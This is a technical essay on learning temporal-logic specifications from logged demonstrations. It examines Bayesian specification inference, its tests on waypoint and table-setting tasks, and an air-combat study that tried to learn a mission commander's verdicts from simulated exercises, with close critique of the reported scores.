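A mission archive contains logs rather than a Markov chain of the air battle, so the chain would have to be built first. Estimating a probability directly from logs takes many comparable runs. If the true survival rate is 90%, the rate observed over 100 flights can easily be six percentage points too high or too low.

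### The vocabulary sets the limit

Bathie and colleagues prove that given formulas can be combined with "and" and "or" to separate accepted logs from rejected logs exactly when, for every pair of an accepted and a rejected log, at least one of the formulas is true of the accepted log and false of the rejected one. If the two logs in a pair produce the same trace, no formula can distinguish them.

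This can easily happen in the toy mission, because *r* records only the last release. A striker that fires three of its four weapons early leaves the same trace as one that holds all four back, if the flights otherwise match. A commander who accepts one flight and rejects the other has a good reason, but no formula over *s*, *e*, *r* and *h* can express it. An exact miner will fail, which at least alerts the engineer. A miner with a noise tolerance may treat the commander's verdict as a mistake. If the two flights also differ in some irrelevant way, such as the step at which the target was hit, the miner will use that difference to separate them and report success.

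Kouteili and colleagues partly address this problem with a miner that works directly on the recorded values. They note that in ordinary LTL mining, someone has to define the true-or-false statements by hand or split the recorded numbers into bits, which makes formulas longer and can introduce spurious relations. Their miner first infers how each variable changes, such as a coordinate going up or down by one, and then mines a temporal formula over those changes and over comparisons between variables. In a set of simple games, controllers built from its specifications won every game on new layouts after at most 20 example games. The rule "never share a square with a hole" carried over to new boards because it compares positions instead of listing specific ones. But the FrozenLake logs contained the coordinates of every hole. If they had recorded only the player and the goal, this miner could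 not have learned that rule either.

Adding every proposition that could matter makes the search harder, since twenty propositions already allow 2²⁰ different letters, over a million. It also increases the number of rules that fit the logs by accident, so the miner needs more logs, and more varied ones, to eliminate them. Someone who knows the mission therefore has to decide what the expert could have been reacting to, such as fuel, a radio call or a wingman's position, and make sure that the log records it and a proposition captures it. If they miss something relevant, more flights will not help, because the labelling function removes the same information from each new log.

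## Bayesian specification inference and its tests against known answers

Most miners return a single formula, even when many others fit the logs equally well. A Bayesian miner gives every candidate formula a probability, so the engineer can see whether one is much more probable than the rest. *Bayesian Inference of Temporal Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (Shah, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) proposes such a method for logs of successful runs only. The journal version, *Supervised Bayesian specification inference from demonstrations* (Shah, Kamath and colleagues, 2023), extends it to logs of failed runs and applies it to simulated air combat. In both papers, the researchers test the method on tasks whose correct formula they already knew.

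### A template with three kinds of clause

The method considers only formulas that join clauses of three kinds with "and":

- **Always:** **G** *p*, for a condition that must hold throughout, such as staying out of a no-fly zone.
- **Eventually:** *c* → **F** *w*, for a subtask *w* that has to happen if condition *c* holds at the start. For example, a dessert spoon must go on the table if the menu includes dessert.
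- **Order:** *c* → (¬*w*₂ **U** *w*₁), which forbids completing subtask *w*₂ before subtask *w*₁, again only if *c* holds at the start.

The engineer supplies the propositions, the labelling function, and the lists of possible "always" conditions and subtasks. The miner only selects which clauses to include. Five conditions and five subtasks allow at most 20 clauses: one for each condition, one for each subtask, and one for each of the ten pairs of subtasks.

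The toy objective **G** *s* ∧ **F** *h* ∧ (¬*r* **U** *e*) fits this template exactly, but other common requirements do not. The template cannot express the rule that an aircraft must turn away after every missile warning, **G**(*p* → **F** *q*), because it checks conditions only at the start. It also cannot express a rule that offers a choice, such as "destroy the radar or stay below its horizon", unless the engineer builds the choice into a proposition.

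Both papers also give an unusual definition of "until", in which the left side must still hold at the step where the right side becomes true. In Flight D, the losses and the last release fall in the same step, so under this definition the flight breaks the commander's ordering clause instead of satisfying it.

### Three priors over orderings

By Bayes' theorem, the probability of a formula given the logs is proportional to its prior probability times its likelihood. The prior is the formula's probability before any logs are seen, and the likelihood is the probability of the logs if the formula is the true requirement.

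For the first two kinds of clause, the prior is a series of weighted coin tosses. Each candidate clause goes into the formula with a probability of 0.8. The orderings need more care, since "A before B" and "B before A" can't both be requirements. Shah and colleagues tried three ways of drawing a consistent ordering at random:

- **Prior 1, a single chain,** puts all the subtasks in one fixed sequence.
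- **Prior 2, a set of chains,** shuffles the subtasks and then cuts the sequence after each one with a probability of 0.3. The order matters within each piece but not between pieces.
- **Prior 3, a forest,** allows branching. One subtask may have to precede two others that have no fixed order between them.

A chain produces one ordering clause for every pair of its members, so four subtasks in a fixed sequence give six clauses. Five subtasks can form 120 single chains, 501 sets of chains or 1,296 forests. If there are also five "always" conditions, prior 2 covers about half a million formulas. For the eight objects in the table-setting task below, prior 2 covers about 200 million formulas and prior 3 about 2.4 billion.

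### How one log changes the odds

A realistic likelihood would require a model of the aircraft, the enemy and the crew. Shah and colleagues use a substitute that depends only on *N*, the number of clauses in the formula. They treat each clause as a fair coin toss, which gives 2ᴺ equally likely combinations of true and false clauses. Only one of these combinations satisfies the formula. If the formula is the true requirement, every accepted log must have that combination, so each is 2ᴺ times as probable as it would be without a requirement. A rejected log can have any of the other 2ᴺ − 1 combinations, so its probability rises only slightly.

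| Expert's verdict on the log | The log satisfies the formula | The log violates the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 2ᴺ | ε (a penalty) |
| Rejected | ε (a penalty) | 2ᴺ / (2ᴺ − 1) |

The reward for longer formulas comes from what Joshua Tenenbaum called the size principle in research on how people learn concepts. If someone draws the numbers 20, 80, 40 and 60 from a hat, the hat probably contains only multiples of 20. A hat full of even numbers is also possible, but it would rarely produce those four draws.

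Suppose a successful log satisfies two candidate formulas, one with three clauses and the other with one. Ignoring the prior, their weights are 2³ = 8 and 2¹ = 2, a ratio of 4 to 1 for the longer formula. The method treats logs as independent and multiplies their ratios, so five such logs give 4⁵ = 1,024 to 1.

If both formulas correctly reject a failed log, the weights are 8/7 and 2. Their ratio is 8/14, or about 0.57, which favours the shorter formula. This is a much weaker effect:

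| Logs | Odds for the three-clause formula |
|---|---|
| 1 accepted | 4 to 1 |
| 5 accepted | 1,024 to 1 |
| 5 accepted, 5 rejected | 62 to 1 |
| 5 accepted, 12 rejected | 1.2 to 1 |
| 5 accepted, 13 rejected | 0.7 to 1 |

It takes thirteen failures to overturn the preference that five successes created.

### How a coincidence becomes a requirement

Suppose the miner has found the commander's three clauses and tests a fourth that the commander never asked for, ¬*h* **U** *r*, "no hit before the last release". If the striker happened to score only with its last weapon in every successful flight, each of these flights doubles the weight of the four-clause formula relative to the three-clause one. After five flights, the formula with the spurious clause is favored by 32 to 1.

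The prior also favors including "always" and "eventually" clauses. An inclusion probability of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1 before the first log, and the odds rise to 128 to 1 for a clause that held in five successful logs. Given only successful logs, the most probable formula therefore contains every "always" and "eventually" clause that held in all of them, whether or not the mission requires it. The air-combat formulas contain such clauses.

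Failed logs can't refute such a clause, because any flight that violates the commander's three clauses also violates a formula that adds a fourth. Failures can reveal a formula that is too weak, because it accepts some of them, but they provide only the small correction calculated above against a formula that is too strict. For four clauses against three, the ratio is 14/15 per failed log, so about ten failures cancel one success. For eight clauses against seven, the ratio is 254/255, and it takes 177 failures to cancel one success.

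Only a successful flight that breaks a spurious clause can give strong evidence against it, so one unusual flight that the commander accepts is much stronger evidence than a long series of failures. The strength of that evidence depends on the penalty ε, which the papers set to 4 × log 2 × the largest possible number of clauses, or about 55 for a task with 20 possible clauses. A likelihood of 55 for a contradicted formula makes no sense when a correct one gets 8, so ε is presumably a penalty on the logarithm of the likelihood, which would make the weight 2⁻⁸⁰. This agrees with the stated intention that one contradicting log should cancel four agreeing ones, since a formula with all 20 clauses gains a factor of 2²⁰ from each log it accepts. An extra clause gains only a factor of 2 per log, so it would need more than 80 further successes to recover from a single exception.

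The factor of 2 assumes that each clause holds by chance with probability 1/2, independently of the others. If 95% of all flights, good and bad, satisfy a clause, a success that satisfies it should raise its odds by a factor of only 1/0.95, or about 1.05. Over 20 successes this comes to a factor of 2.8, whereas the method multiplies the odds by about a million. The method also counts redundant clauses. "A before B" and "B before C" together imply "A before C", but the method counts all three. A fixed sequence of four subtasks has six pairwise orderings, so it gets a factor of 2⁶ = 64 per log, although a random sequence would match it once in 24 attempts.

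One remedy is to measure how often a clause holds by chance. Shah and colleagues note that a 2018 method by Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues does this by comparing how often demonstrations satisfy a formula with how often random behaviour does. The likelihood that Shah and colleagues use is the special case in which demonstrators almost never fail and every clause has a 50% chance of holding at random.

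An earlier paper, *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2017), also uses random behaviour as the baseline. It defines the violation cost of a run as the smallest number of time steps one must delete for the run to satisfy the formula, with later steps counting for less. The program looks for short formulas with a low violation cost on the demonstrations and a high one on random behaviour, so adding a clause that random behaviour also satisfies does not improve a formula's score. The program needs a model of the environment that gives the probability of every outcome of every action. Kasenberg and Scheutz had such a model for each of their two simple test domains, but building one for an air battle would be a large project of its own.

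### Sampling the formulas

Converting the weights into probabilities exactly would mean dividing each by the sum over all formulas, which is impractical with hundreds of millions of them. Shah and colleagues instead use Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random walk through the formulas. At each step, the program proposes a new formula and compares its weight, the prior times the likelihood, with that of the current one. The program moves to the new formula if its weight is higher, and otherwise moves with a probability equal to the new weight divided by the current one. In the long run, the share of steps spent on each formula approaches that formula's probability.

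The journal article gives an example with two subtasks and two logs. In the first log *w*₁ comes before *w*₂, and in the second *w*₂ comes first. The walk's current formula is **F** *w*₁ ∧ **F** *w*₂, and the program proposes adding ¬*w*₂ **U** *w*₁. The first log, which the expert accepted, doubles the proposed formula's weight. If the expert also accepted the second log, the proposed formula wrongly rejects it, and the program almost certainly keeps the current formula. If the expert rejected the second log, the current formula wrongly accepts it, and the program almost certainly switches to the proposed one.

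Shah and colleagues drew 10,000 samples in each run, discarded the first 100, and took the most probable formula as their best estimate. A run of this length visits only a tiny fraction of the possible formulas for a large task, so it can miss the best one.

### Threats and waypoints

The first test was a flat map with waypoints to visit and circular threat zones to avoid. A program generated successful runs from a known formula, with the threats in new random positions each time. A waypoint inside a threat zone counted as inaccessible, and the agent didn't have to visit it. The three scenarios differed mainly in their ordering rules:

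| | Waypoints | Required order | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario 1 | 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | Prior 2 found the exact formula given enough runs; prior 3 had not found it with 30 |
| Scenario 2 | 5 | 1, 3, 5; the others at any time | With 10 or more runs, the correct formula was among the five most probable under priors 2 and 3 |
| Scenario 3 (2023 only) | 5 | None | With 10 or more runs, the correct formula was the most probable under priors 2 and 3 |

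In Scenario 1, Shah and colleagues also tried a likelihood that gives all consistent formulas the same weight regardless of length. It favoured simple formulas that were true of every run but described little of the task. The method therefore needs the reward for extra clauses to learn a full specification from successes alone, but this reward also lets in the spurious clauses.

Prior 3 tended to add orderings that were not in the correct formula. Shah and colleagues attribute this to a bias towards long chains, but their published settings seem to have the opposite effect, so the cause is unclear. For five waypoints, those settings give "no order at all" a prior probability of about 21% under prior 3 and less than 1% under prior 2.

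Ten runs were enough in Scenario 3 because the agent was free to vary its route. If it visits five waypoints in random order, each pair has a 1 in 512 chance of coming out in the same order in all ten runs. With ten pairs, that gives an average of about 0.02 accidental rules, compared with 0.6 after five runs. People with habits produce many more accidental rules. A crew that attacks the northern site first 95% of the time, with no order to do so, has a 60% chance of doing it in all ten flights. The scenarios show that the method can recover a formula from varied runs, but they give little indication of how many logs it would need from such a crew.

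NeurIPS (2018) published anonymous reviewers' comments with the original paper. One reviewer objected that the results came from a single run of each experiment. Another called the experiments "very weak" and far too simple. A third praised the combination of Bayesian learning and temporal logic and considered the experiments suitable.

### The fork and the spoon

In the second test, six participants set a dinner table 71 times in total while a motion-capture system tracked their wrists and eight objects (three dishes, three pieces of cutlery, a glass and a mug). The correct formula had 12 clauses. One requires the participant's wrists never to come too close to a centrepiece. Eight, one per object, require the object to reach its place if the menu calls for it. The other three require the large plate to go down before the small plate, and both before the bowl.

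Under prior 2, the correct formula was among the five most probable in every case. Under prior 3, the miner added orderings. With all 71 demonstrations, its most probable formula had one extra clause, which required the fork to go down before the spoon. Nobody had asked for this order, and participants had broken it in four of the 71 demonstrations, so the miner had reported a common habit as a requirement.

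If ε works as described above, the four exceptions should have been enough to remove the rule. With 37 possible clauses, each exception would reduce the longer formula's likelihood by a factor of at least 2¹⁴⁸, while the 67 demonstrations that followed the rule would raise it by a factor of only 2⁶⁷. Either the program penalised contradictions much less than this, or the random walk ended before reaching the better formula. Either way, the reported probabilities are less reliable than the theory suggests. A habit without exceptions would be a worse problem, because the method would include it even when working as intended.

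Both papers report more than 90% similarity between the learned and correct formulas. They measure similarity as the number of clauses the two formulas share, divided by the number that appear in either. The formula with the fork rule shares 12 of 13 clauses with the correct one, so it scores 92%. A formula can therefore score above 90% and still contain a false requirement, and each false clause lowers the score less in a longer formula.

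Shah and colleagues count such additions separately as "extra" orders and say that they over-constrain the task without causing incorrect behaviour. This is true for a robot that sets the table, since a table set fork first is still set correctly. But a program that judges others' work, as a mission-log checker does, can reject correct work because of an extra order. A monitor with the fork rule would have failed four of the 71 correct demonstrations.

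In both tests, the researchers wrote the correct formula in the same template that the miner searched, supplied all the propositions it needed, and used only correct demonstrations. Success shows that the likelihood and the sampling can find a formula under these conditions, but it is no evidence that an expert's judgement fits the template. If it doesn't, the method still distributes a total probability of 1 over the template's formulas, and one may have a high probability simply because the others are worse.

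### Run times and the comparison with TempLogIn

On an ordinary desktop computer, inference took about 10 minutes for 5 demonstrations and 90 minutes for 50. Shah and colleagues compared the method with TempLogIn, a signal temporal logic miner that Kong, Jones and Belta published in 2017. TempLogIn tests all formulas of one length before moving to the next, and it needs both successful and failed runs. With a limit of three clauses, it finished in 33 minutes, but its formulas contained none of the always, eventually or order rules the researchers were looking for. With limits of five and ten clauses, it had not finished after 24 hours.

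This comparison mostly shows the value of prior knowledge. TempLogIn had to find the thresholds that turn positions into true-or-false statements, while the researchers gave the Bayesian method those statements and the template. The correct formula for Scenario 1 can have up to 15 clauses, far more than a three-clause search can cover. The result is also from 2018, and Bolt and the graphics-processor miner, released at least six years later, search much faster than the tools of that time. The comparison therefore does not show that the Bayesian method is faster than current miners.

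### Later methods that ask the expert

If only an accepted exception can remove a spurious clause, an obvious improvement is to have the robot produce a possible exception and ask whether it is acceptable. *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks* (Shah, Wadhwania and Shah, 2020) extends the Bayesian method in this way. After two demonstrations, the robot looks for a way of doing the task whose chance of being acceptable, by its current probabilities, is as close as possible to 50%. It performs the task that way, and the teacher accepts or rejects the result.

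For example, suppose the robot is unsure whether the plate must go down before the bowl. It can settle the question by placing only the bowl. It would learn nothing from placing the plate and then the bowl, because that is acceptable either way. In the toy mission, the equivalent is a simulated flight in which the striker hits the target with its first weapon and meets all the commander's real requirements. If the commander accepts the flight, the rule "no hit before the last release" is no longer credible.

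Shah and colleagues tested this on the threat-and-waypoint task, letting the learner ask one to six questions. They simulated 200 runs for each number of questions, with a new correct formula in every run. For comparison, a second learner received the same total number of examples, all of them successful demonstrations. Both learners ended up about equally confident, but the one that asked questions inferred formulas closer to the correct ones, and its advantage grew with the number of examples. The other learner was often confident in a wrong formula. Shah and colleagues suggest that repeated, identical demonstrations made it favour over-strict formulas, as would be expected from the 2ᴺ reward.

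In another study, 27 people each taught a robot to set a table with two demonstrations and three questions. The robot then set the table three times for each person and made no mistakes. However, its most probable formula was wrong for 11 people: 7 of the 21 who taught the first task and 4 of the 6 who taught the second. In six of these 11 cases, the formula was wrong by a single clause. Good behaviour in a few trials is therefore weak evidence that a learned formula is correct.

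The simulated teacher in these experiments never made mistakes, and the method assumes the same of a human teacher. It also assumes that the trace is accurate. Sensors on a real aircraft can fail or lose data, so a proposition that was true in flight may be false in the trace. Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes (2026), in *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty*, address this problem with a non-Bayesian method. For each recorded trace, their program considers a group of traces that differ from it in a few entries. It then looks for the smallest formula that fits at least one trace in each group. They report that when the traces are uncertain, the resulting formulas are closer to the correct ones than those of earlier LTL miners. The approach does not solve the problem of habits, since a habit and a rule look the same even in an accurate trace.

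*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) describes the most thorough questioning method so far. The program lists all formulas up to a certain size that fit the labelled traces, without using the three-part template. It takes the smallest as its hypothesis, picks a rival from the list, and constructs a trace that satisfies only one of the two. The teacher's label eliminates every formula it contradicts, including at least one of these two. If no such trace exists, the two formulas are equivalent, and the program drops the rival without asking the teacher. If the correct formula is on the list and the program compares all rivals, it will find that formula or an equivalent one.

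In tests with 36 known formulas, the program found every one when it compared all the candidates, of which there were up to 5.1 million. After ten initial traces, it needed an average of 6.2 more labels when it could use any sequence of events, and 2.5 when it had to choose sequences that were possible in a given environment. The teacher can also give hints in plain language, such as "the object should be delivered after a pickup", and correct hints reduced the number of questions by up to 16%.

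These results are much better than the Bayesian method's in 2018, but they are for shorter formulas. Roy and Huang report that building the list took 8.8 seconds for formulas of size 7. The table-setting formula has a size of at least 38 by their measure, and the time and memory needed grow with the number of possible formulas. Their teacher was a program that had the correct formula and always answered correctly. A commander who mislabels one flight could permanently remove the correct formula from the list, whereas the Bayesian method would only lower its probability.

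## The air-combat study: learning a mission commander's judgement from simulated exercises

In their journal article, Shah and colleagues also applied the method to a problem where nobody knew the correct formula in advance, unlike in the waypoint and table-setting tests. An experienced commander watched 24 simulated air missions and judged whether each had met its objectives, and the researchers used the program to try to learn the rules behind those verdicts. MIT and Lockheed Martin carried out the study, with funding from Lockheed Martin and the US Air Force Research Laboratory.

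*Man-Machine Interoperation in Training for Large Force Exercise Air Missions* (Craven, Oden and colleagues, 2019) describes the same missions in more detail and explains their purpose. A large-force exercise is a combat training mission with several groups of aircraft, each with its own role. The best-known series is Red Flag at Nellis Air Force Base. After each mission, the commander leads a debrief in which the crews reconstruct what happened and work out why they met or missed each objective. The researchers wanted software that would score the objectives automatically and let the commander check the result.

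### Twenty-four missions from twelve scripts

Craven and colleagues knew of no recorded missions they had permission to use, so they made their own in Joint Semi-Automated Forces (JSAF), a military simulator in which the computer controls every aircraft. The friendly side always had 18 aircraft: eight escort fighters, eight F-16CJs to attack ground-based air defences, and two F-16 strikers with two guided bombs each. The escorts go in first. The strikers follow and must bomb a target within a set time window, and then all the aircraft leave.

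A mission commander with Red Flag experience helped the team write twelve variants of this mission. Several involve "contracts", the pilots' term for code words that oblige other aircraft to do something. "Millertime", for example, signals to the escorts that the strikers have dropped their bombs and everyone can go home.

| Variant | What happens | What should fail |
|---|---|---|
| C | The mission goes as planned | Nothing |
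| J, K | The strikers wait briefly for threats to clear, or detour around a patrol | Nothing |
| A, B, L | Aircraft miss, misunderstand or ignore a contract | A contract |
| F, G | More than half of the escorts are lost, with an abort (F) or without one (G) | An objective |
| H | The strikers wait about seven minutes and miss the time window | An objective |
| I | The strikers go in too early and come under fire | The escorts' task |
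| M | Friendly aircraft shoot down a non-military jet | Identification of targets |
| N | The strikers bomb the wrong target | An objective |

The team meant to run each variant twice, but ran B three times and A once by mistake. An F-22 pilot who had commanded several Red Flag missions then watched all 24 recordings and filled in a questionnaire on each. The variants had letter codes so that their descriptions wouldn't influence him, but he watched the runs of each variant back to back, so his judgement of the first run may have affected his judgement of the next.

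Scripts told the aircraft when to enter, patrol and leave, and no person or learned AI agent flew any of them. The team changed the outcome mostly by adding enemy aircraft, though in variant F they paused the simulation and ordered all the aircraft home. The commander judged the combined result of 18 aircraft, so his verdicts give little evidence of whether any one of them behaved well. The questionnaire also covered each group's tasks, which would be closer to judging a single autopilot, but Craven and colleagues had too few examples to learn his judgement of those tasks.

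### What the program could see

The commander judged four objectives, and the journal article covers three of them:

- **Air superiority:** gain and maintain it.
- **Target:** destroy the assigned target within the time window.
- **Losses:** lose no more than 25% of the friendly aircraft.

The fourth objective was to suppress the enemy's ground-based air defences. The commander gave a verdict on it for every mission, but the team could not derive accurate propositions about the missile sites from the simulator's data. Without these propositions, a miner had nothing to connect the verdicts to, so the team dropped the objective.

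For the other three, experts helped choose eleven propositions. Three are true once hostile aircraft losses reach 50%, 75% or 100%, and three are true while friendly losses are below 25%, 50% or 75%. The remaining five cover whether a striker has come under fire, whether a striker has been shot down, whether the strikers are in the on-target phase of their flight, whether they have released their last weapon, and whether the assigned target has been hit.

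Shah and colleagues then sorted the propositions into five candidates for "always" clauses and six candidates for "eventually" and ordering clauses. The six candidates form 15 pairs that could be ordered, so a formula can have up to 26 clauses. Under prior 2, which allows several separate chains of subtasks, the template contains about 8.3 million formulas.

Twenty-four verdicts are very few for choosing among so many candidate formulas, especially when most of the missions come in pairs. If the runs of each variant produce similar traces, a formula can be tested on only twelve kinds of mission. There are 2¹² = 4,096 ways to accept or reject the twelve, so on average about 2,000 formulas would give identical verdicts on all the data. The choice between them then depends on the prior and the preference for longer formulas.

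The vocabulary also leaves out things that mattered to the commander. It has no proposition for a contract, although three variants depend on one, and none for the identity of an aircraft that was shot down. Craven and colleagues concluded during the project that a contract is part of the context the software needs, since the same manoeuvre can be right after one radio call and wrong after another. More surprisingly, the vocabulary has no proposition for whether the time window is open, although the window is part of the target objective.

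### Scores on missions the program had not seen

Shah and colleagues used four-fold cross-validation. They split the 24 missions into four groups of six, trained on three groups, tested on the fourth, and repeated this until each group had been the test set.

They report weighted F1 scores. The F1 score for "achieved" is 2*T* / (2*T* + *E*), where *T* is the number of missions correctly classified as achieved and *E* is the number of misclassified missions. The score for "failed" uses the same formula, with *T* as the number of missions correctly classified as failed. The weighted score is the average of the two, weighted by the number of missions in each class.

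| Method | Air superiority | Target | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four recurrent neural networks | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| Transformer | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Transformer also trained on mission phases | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| Bayesian miner, prior 2 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| Bayesian miner, prior 3 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.88 |
| Bayesian miner, prior 2, scored on its own training data | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.96 |

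The four recurrent networks, which process a log step by step, have identical scores because they learned nothing and each gave the same answer for every mission. The commander judged that 16 of the 24 missions had achieved air superiority. A program that always answers "achieved" makes eight errors, so it scores 32/40 = 0.8 on that class and 0 on the other. The weighted average is 0.8 × 16/24 = 0.533, which matches to three decimals the networks' score in the article's 2021 preprint. A constant guess scores 2*p*²/(1 + *p*), where *p* is the share of the more common verdict. For the losses objective, where 15 of the 24 missions received the more common verdict, this gives 0.481, which is also the networks' exact score.

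The preprint has no other baselines, so its finding that the miner beats neural networks shows only that the miner beats a constant guess. The networks could not fit even their own training data, which suggests a problem with the models or their training, and not only that 18 missions were too few. The journal version's results with transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, support this. The simpler of its two transformers learned from the same 18 missions well enough to beat the miner on air superiority and the target. The article still concludes that the miner agrees more closely with the expert than supervised learning does, which its own results contradict for two of the three objectives.

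The preprint and the journal version also differ slightly in scoring method. In the preprint, Shah and colleagues collected the predictions for all 24 missions before scoring them, while the journal article describes an average over the four groups. The older scores hardly changed, and the only visible difference is in prior 3's score on the target objective, which went from 0.676 to 0.66. The transformers' scores may therefore not be strictly comparable with the miner's.

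### The same results as numbers of missions

Craven and colleagues report plain accuracy, which is easier to interpret. Together with the F1 scores in the preprint, it also shows what kinds of errors the miner made under prior 2. The last two columns below are reconstructed from both sets of figures.

| Objective | Achieved / failed | Constant guess: correct | Miner: correct | Successes rejected | Failures accepted |
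|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air superiority | 16 / 8 | 16 | 16 | 5 | 3 |
| Target | 16 / 8 | 16 | 17 | 4 | 3 |
| Losses | 15 / 9 | 15 | 21 | 3 | 0 |

On air superiority, the miner judged as many missions correctly as a program that accepts every mission. It caught five of the eight failures, all of which that program would miss, but it also rejected five missions that the commander had passed. On the target objective, it judged one more mission correctly than that program.

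Only the result for losses is clearly better than guessing, and a miner is least necessary for this objective. A short program can count the friendly aircraft shot down and check the total against the 25% limit, which for 18 aircraft falls between four and five losses. If the commander applied the objective as written, this program would have been right about all 24 missions, compared with 21 for the miner. Learning would be much more valuable for air superiority, which is harder to define.

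Even the figure of 21 is uncertain. If the missions were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the true accuracy would be about 68% to 97%, but they were not, because most have a twin from the same script. In a random split into four groups of six, the twin of a test mission has a 78% chance of being in the training data. Neither publication says whether the team kept twins in the same group. If each variant counts only once, the interval includes the 62.5% accuracy achieved by always guessing the same outcome.

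The commander's consistency is also unknown, because nobody else judged the missions and he didn't judge them again later. A program that matches him on 21 of 24 missions is as good as a second expert if two commanders would agree on only 21, but it has room to improve if they would agree on all 24.

According to Craven and colleagues, the program combined multiple formulas to make these held-out predictions. It counted a mission as successful if the formulas that accept it had at least half of the total probability. An engineer who wants a readable specification would normally use only the most probable formula, which could be more or less accurate on new missions than the combination.

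### A figure that changed its meaning

The miner's best-known result, an accuracy of 0.92 to 0.96, appears in the abstract of the paper by Craven and colleagues. It comes from training the miner on all 24 missions and testing it on the same 24. On missions outside the training data, accuracy was 0.667, 0.708 and 0.875.

The abstract also applies the figure to mission phases, such as the strikers' approach or the flight home. A neural network identified these phases without using temporal logic. Its best version correctly classified an average of 92.3% of time steps in missions not used to train it, so the claim about phases has better support than the claim about objectives.

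The US Air Force Research Laboratory, which sponsored the work, then repeated the figure but gave it yet another meaning. In *Emerging Innovations for Next Generation Mission Planning and Debrief*, Gluck, Ziegler and colleagues (2019) give 0.92 to 0.96 as the accuracy for mission phases and aircraft states. But Craven and colleagues report no accuracy for the aircraft states, such as "engaging a threat", which came from hand-written rules that the team and the commander checked by eye.

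Gluck and colleagues also tested parts of their wider system alongside a real Red Flag exercise, where an expert used them to plan two missions and saved an average of 130 minutes. That trial covered only planning, so the evidence for the debriefing software comes entirely from the 24 simulated missions.

### Learning from successes alone

The journal article adds a test in which the program trained only on successful missions. Shah and colleagues held back about a fifth of the successes and tested on these and all the failures. They conclude that the miner vastly outperformed the transformer, which accepted every mission, including the failures.

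The published scores are labelled as weighted F1, but they match the F1 score for the "achieved" class alone. On that reading, each test set had four successes, and the miner's results were as follows:

| Objective | Successes accepted | Failures rejected | Miner's F1 | Transformer's F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air superiority | 2 of 4 | 5 of 8 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| Target | 2 of 4 | 8 of 8 | 0.66 | 0.50 |
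| Losses | 3 of 4 | 6 of 9 | 0.60 | 0.47 |

The transformer is a weak baseline here because it was trained only on examples labelled "achieved", so nothing in its training taught it to give any other answer. A better baseline would be a program that lists every clause that held in all the training successes and rejects any mission that violates one. This comparison would show whether the Bayesian calculation adds anything.

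The miner rejected many failures without having been given any examples of failure, but it also rejected five of the twelve successes in the test sets. Such errors are expected because the method favours extra clauses. For air superiority, the miner had a lower F1 score than the transformer that accepted everything.

The result for losses is hard to explain. If the commander followed the 25% rule, every success in the training data satisfied the clause "friendly losses always stay below 25%". The method strongly favours including such a clause, and a formula with it would reject all nine failures, yet the mined formula accepted three of them. (The article gives the share of failures rejected as 0.63, which is impossible with nine failures, but 6 out of 9 fits the F1 score.) The random search may have missed the best formula, or the commander's verdicts may not have followed the rule as written,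 for instance because he failed some missions for other reasons. He failed nine missions on this objective, although the scripts called for heavy losses in only four, those of variants F and G. A list of losses and verdicts for each mission would show which explanation is right.

### The three formulas

Shah and colleagues also trained the miner on all 24 missions and published the most probable formula for each objective. Anyone can read the conditions a formula imposes, which is an advantage over the transformer.

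| Clause | Air superiority | Target | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly losses always stay below | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| No striker is ever shot down | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No striker ever comes under fire | Yes | No | Yes |
| Hostile losses eventually reach | 75% | 100% | 75% |
| The strikers eventually enter the on-target phase | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The strikers eventually release their last weapon | Yes | Yes | Yes |
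| The assigned target is eventually hit | No | Yes | No |
| Order | 50% of hostile aircraft down before the last release | All hostile aircraft down before the time window closes | None |

The formula for **air superiority** has seven clauses. Its ordering clause is the commander's rule from the toy mission, ¬*r* **U** *e*. This is sensible because strikers who can wait until half of the enemy fighters are gone probably have some freedom to operate. Shah and colleagues also consider the ban on firing at the strikers consistent with air superiority.

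Other clauses are less convincing. A force can control the air even if the strikers bring a bomb home, or if most of the enemy fighters retreat instead of being shot down. The method also rewards both the clause that no striker comes under fire and the clause that no striker is shot down, although the second adds almost nothing to the first, since a striker that never comes under fire will not be shot down.

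The **target** formula includes the essential requirement that the strikers hit the assigned target. It also allows enemy fire at the strikers, which makes sense because they can come under fire and still succeed. But it requires friendly forces to shoot down every hostile aircraft, which Shah and colleagues call seemingly unnecessary. A mission fails this formula if it destroys the target on time but one enemy fighter is still flying.

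The formula can also be too lenient. Suppose the escorts shoot down every enemy fighter, and the strikers then hit the target ten minutes after the window has closed. This violates the stated objective, but no proposition compares the time of the hit with the window, so the formula would accept the mission unless the program that labels the on-target phase already accounts for the time. Shah and colleagues describe the ordering clause in terms of the window's closing, but none of their listed propositions represents that moment, so the clause presumably refers to the on-target phase or the last weapon release.

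Only the first of the six clauses in the **losses** formula expresses the objective. The other five concern the strikers and the enemy's losses. The air-superiority formula consists of the same six clauses followed by the ordering clause, so the miner produced almost the same formula for two different judgements by the commander. The shared clauses probably describe what a good mission looked like in this set of scripts rather than what either objective means.

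The published scores also conflict with this overlap. Every mission that satisfies the air-superiority formula also satisfies the losses formula, so the first can't accept more missions than the second. But the article reports that each formula made one error on the 24 missions and scored 0.959, a score possible only if the error was a rejected success. The air-superiority formula would then have accepted 15 missions and the losses formula 14. Perhaps the scores belong to the weighted vote of many formulas, or the article's description of the clauses is incomplete. In either case, the printed formulas may not perform as well as their published scores indicate.

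### A safe return that counts as a failure

Consider a mission in which bad weather closes in on the target and the commander recalls the strikers before they reach it. By then, the escorts have shot down two of eight enemy fighters. Nobody has fired at the strikers, and all 18 friendly aircraft land safely. The friendly side has lost 0% of its aircraft, so it has clearly met the objective of losing no more than 25%. The learned losses formula gives a different answer:

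| Clause in the losses formula | Value |
|---|---|
| Friendly losses always stay below 25% | True |
| No striker is ever shot down | True |
| No striker ever comes under fire | True |
| Hostile losses eventually reach 75% | False |
| The strikers eventually enter the on-target phase | False |
| The strikers eventually release their last weapon | False |

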